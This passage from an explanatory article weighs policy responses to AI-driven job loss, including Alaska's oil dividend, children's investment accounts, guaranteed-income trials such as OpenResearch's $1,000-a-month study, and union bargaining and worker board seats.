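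Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Alaska's experience supports the idea of a dividend, but doesn't show what would happen if a government took shares from AI companies.

Another approach is to make more people shareholders. A 2025 federal law puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 6% a year after inflation, the deposit would be worth about $2,900 after 18 years. But families can add up to $5,000 a year, and a child whose parents added the full amount every year would have about $157,000. The accounts could therefore increase the number of shareholders and still widen the wealth gap.

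Starting in 2007, a randomised trial in Oklahoma gave newborns $1,000 each in college savings accounts. At about age four, recipients from disadvantaged families showed better social and emotional development. The children have only recently become adults, so the trial cannot yet show whether the accounts reduced inequality later in life.

### Cash payments

Cash payments could replace some lost wages without requiring anyone to prove that AI took their job. Andrew Yang ran for US president in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, largely in response to automation. At the current population, this would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, equal to nearly three-quarters of all corporate profits. The cost is the strongest objection, although the government could recover part of it by taxing people with higher incomes.

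The research organisation OpenResearch, partly funded by Altman and OpenAI, tested payments of this size. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. In 2024, Eva Vivalt and co-authors reported that the larger payments reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. People who received the larger payments had about $1,500 a year less income from other sources than the comparison group, but still had much more money overall. The quality of their jobs did not clearly improve.

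Some of the reduction in work may be worthwhile, such as when it gives parents more time with their children. But the participants were aged 21 to 40 and mostly did not lose jobs to AI, so displaced professionals might respond differently. A trial with 1,000 recipients also can't measure the effects of giving everybody the money. For example, employers might have to raise wages to attract staff, and landlords might raise rents.

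### Stronger bargaining

Unions can bargain over pay and over how employers introduce AI. In the single-seller example, the remaining staff would get $15 instead of $10 if they could claim half of the profit left after price cuts. The AFL-CIO is the main American supporter of this approach. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that prevents studios from requiring them to use AI.

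Collective bargaining might help existing staff at the expense of people looking for a first job. Higher pay would give employers more reason to automate, and if an agreement prevented layoffs, they could still cut staff by hiring fewer beginners. Agreements that cover a whole industry, or that include training places, would partly address this problem.

Giving workers formal influence over a company also doesn't guarantee higher pay. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring certain new companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but kept the rule for existing ones. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change, and found that board seats had no clear effect on wages, while companies with worker representatives invested more. But the other board members can outvote a minority, so this is weaker evidence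 about unions that can strike.
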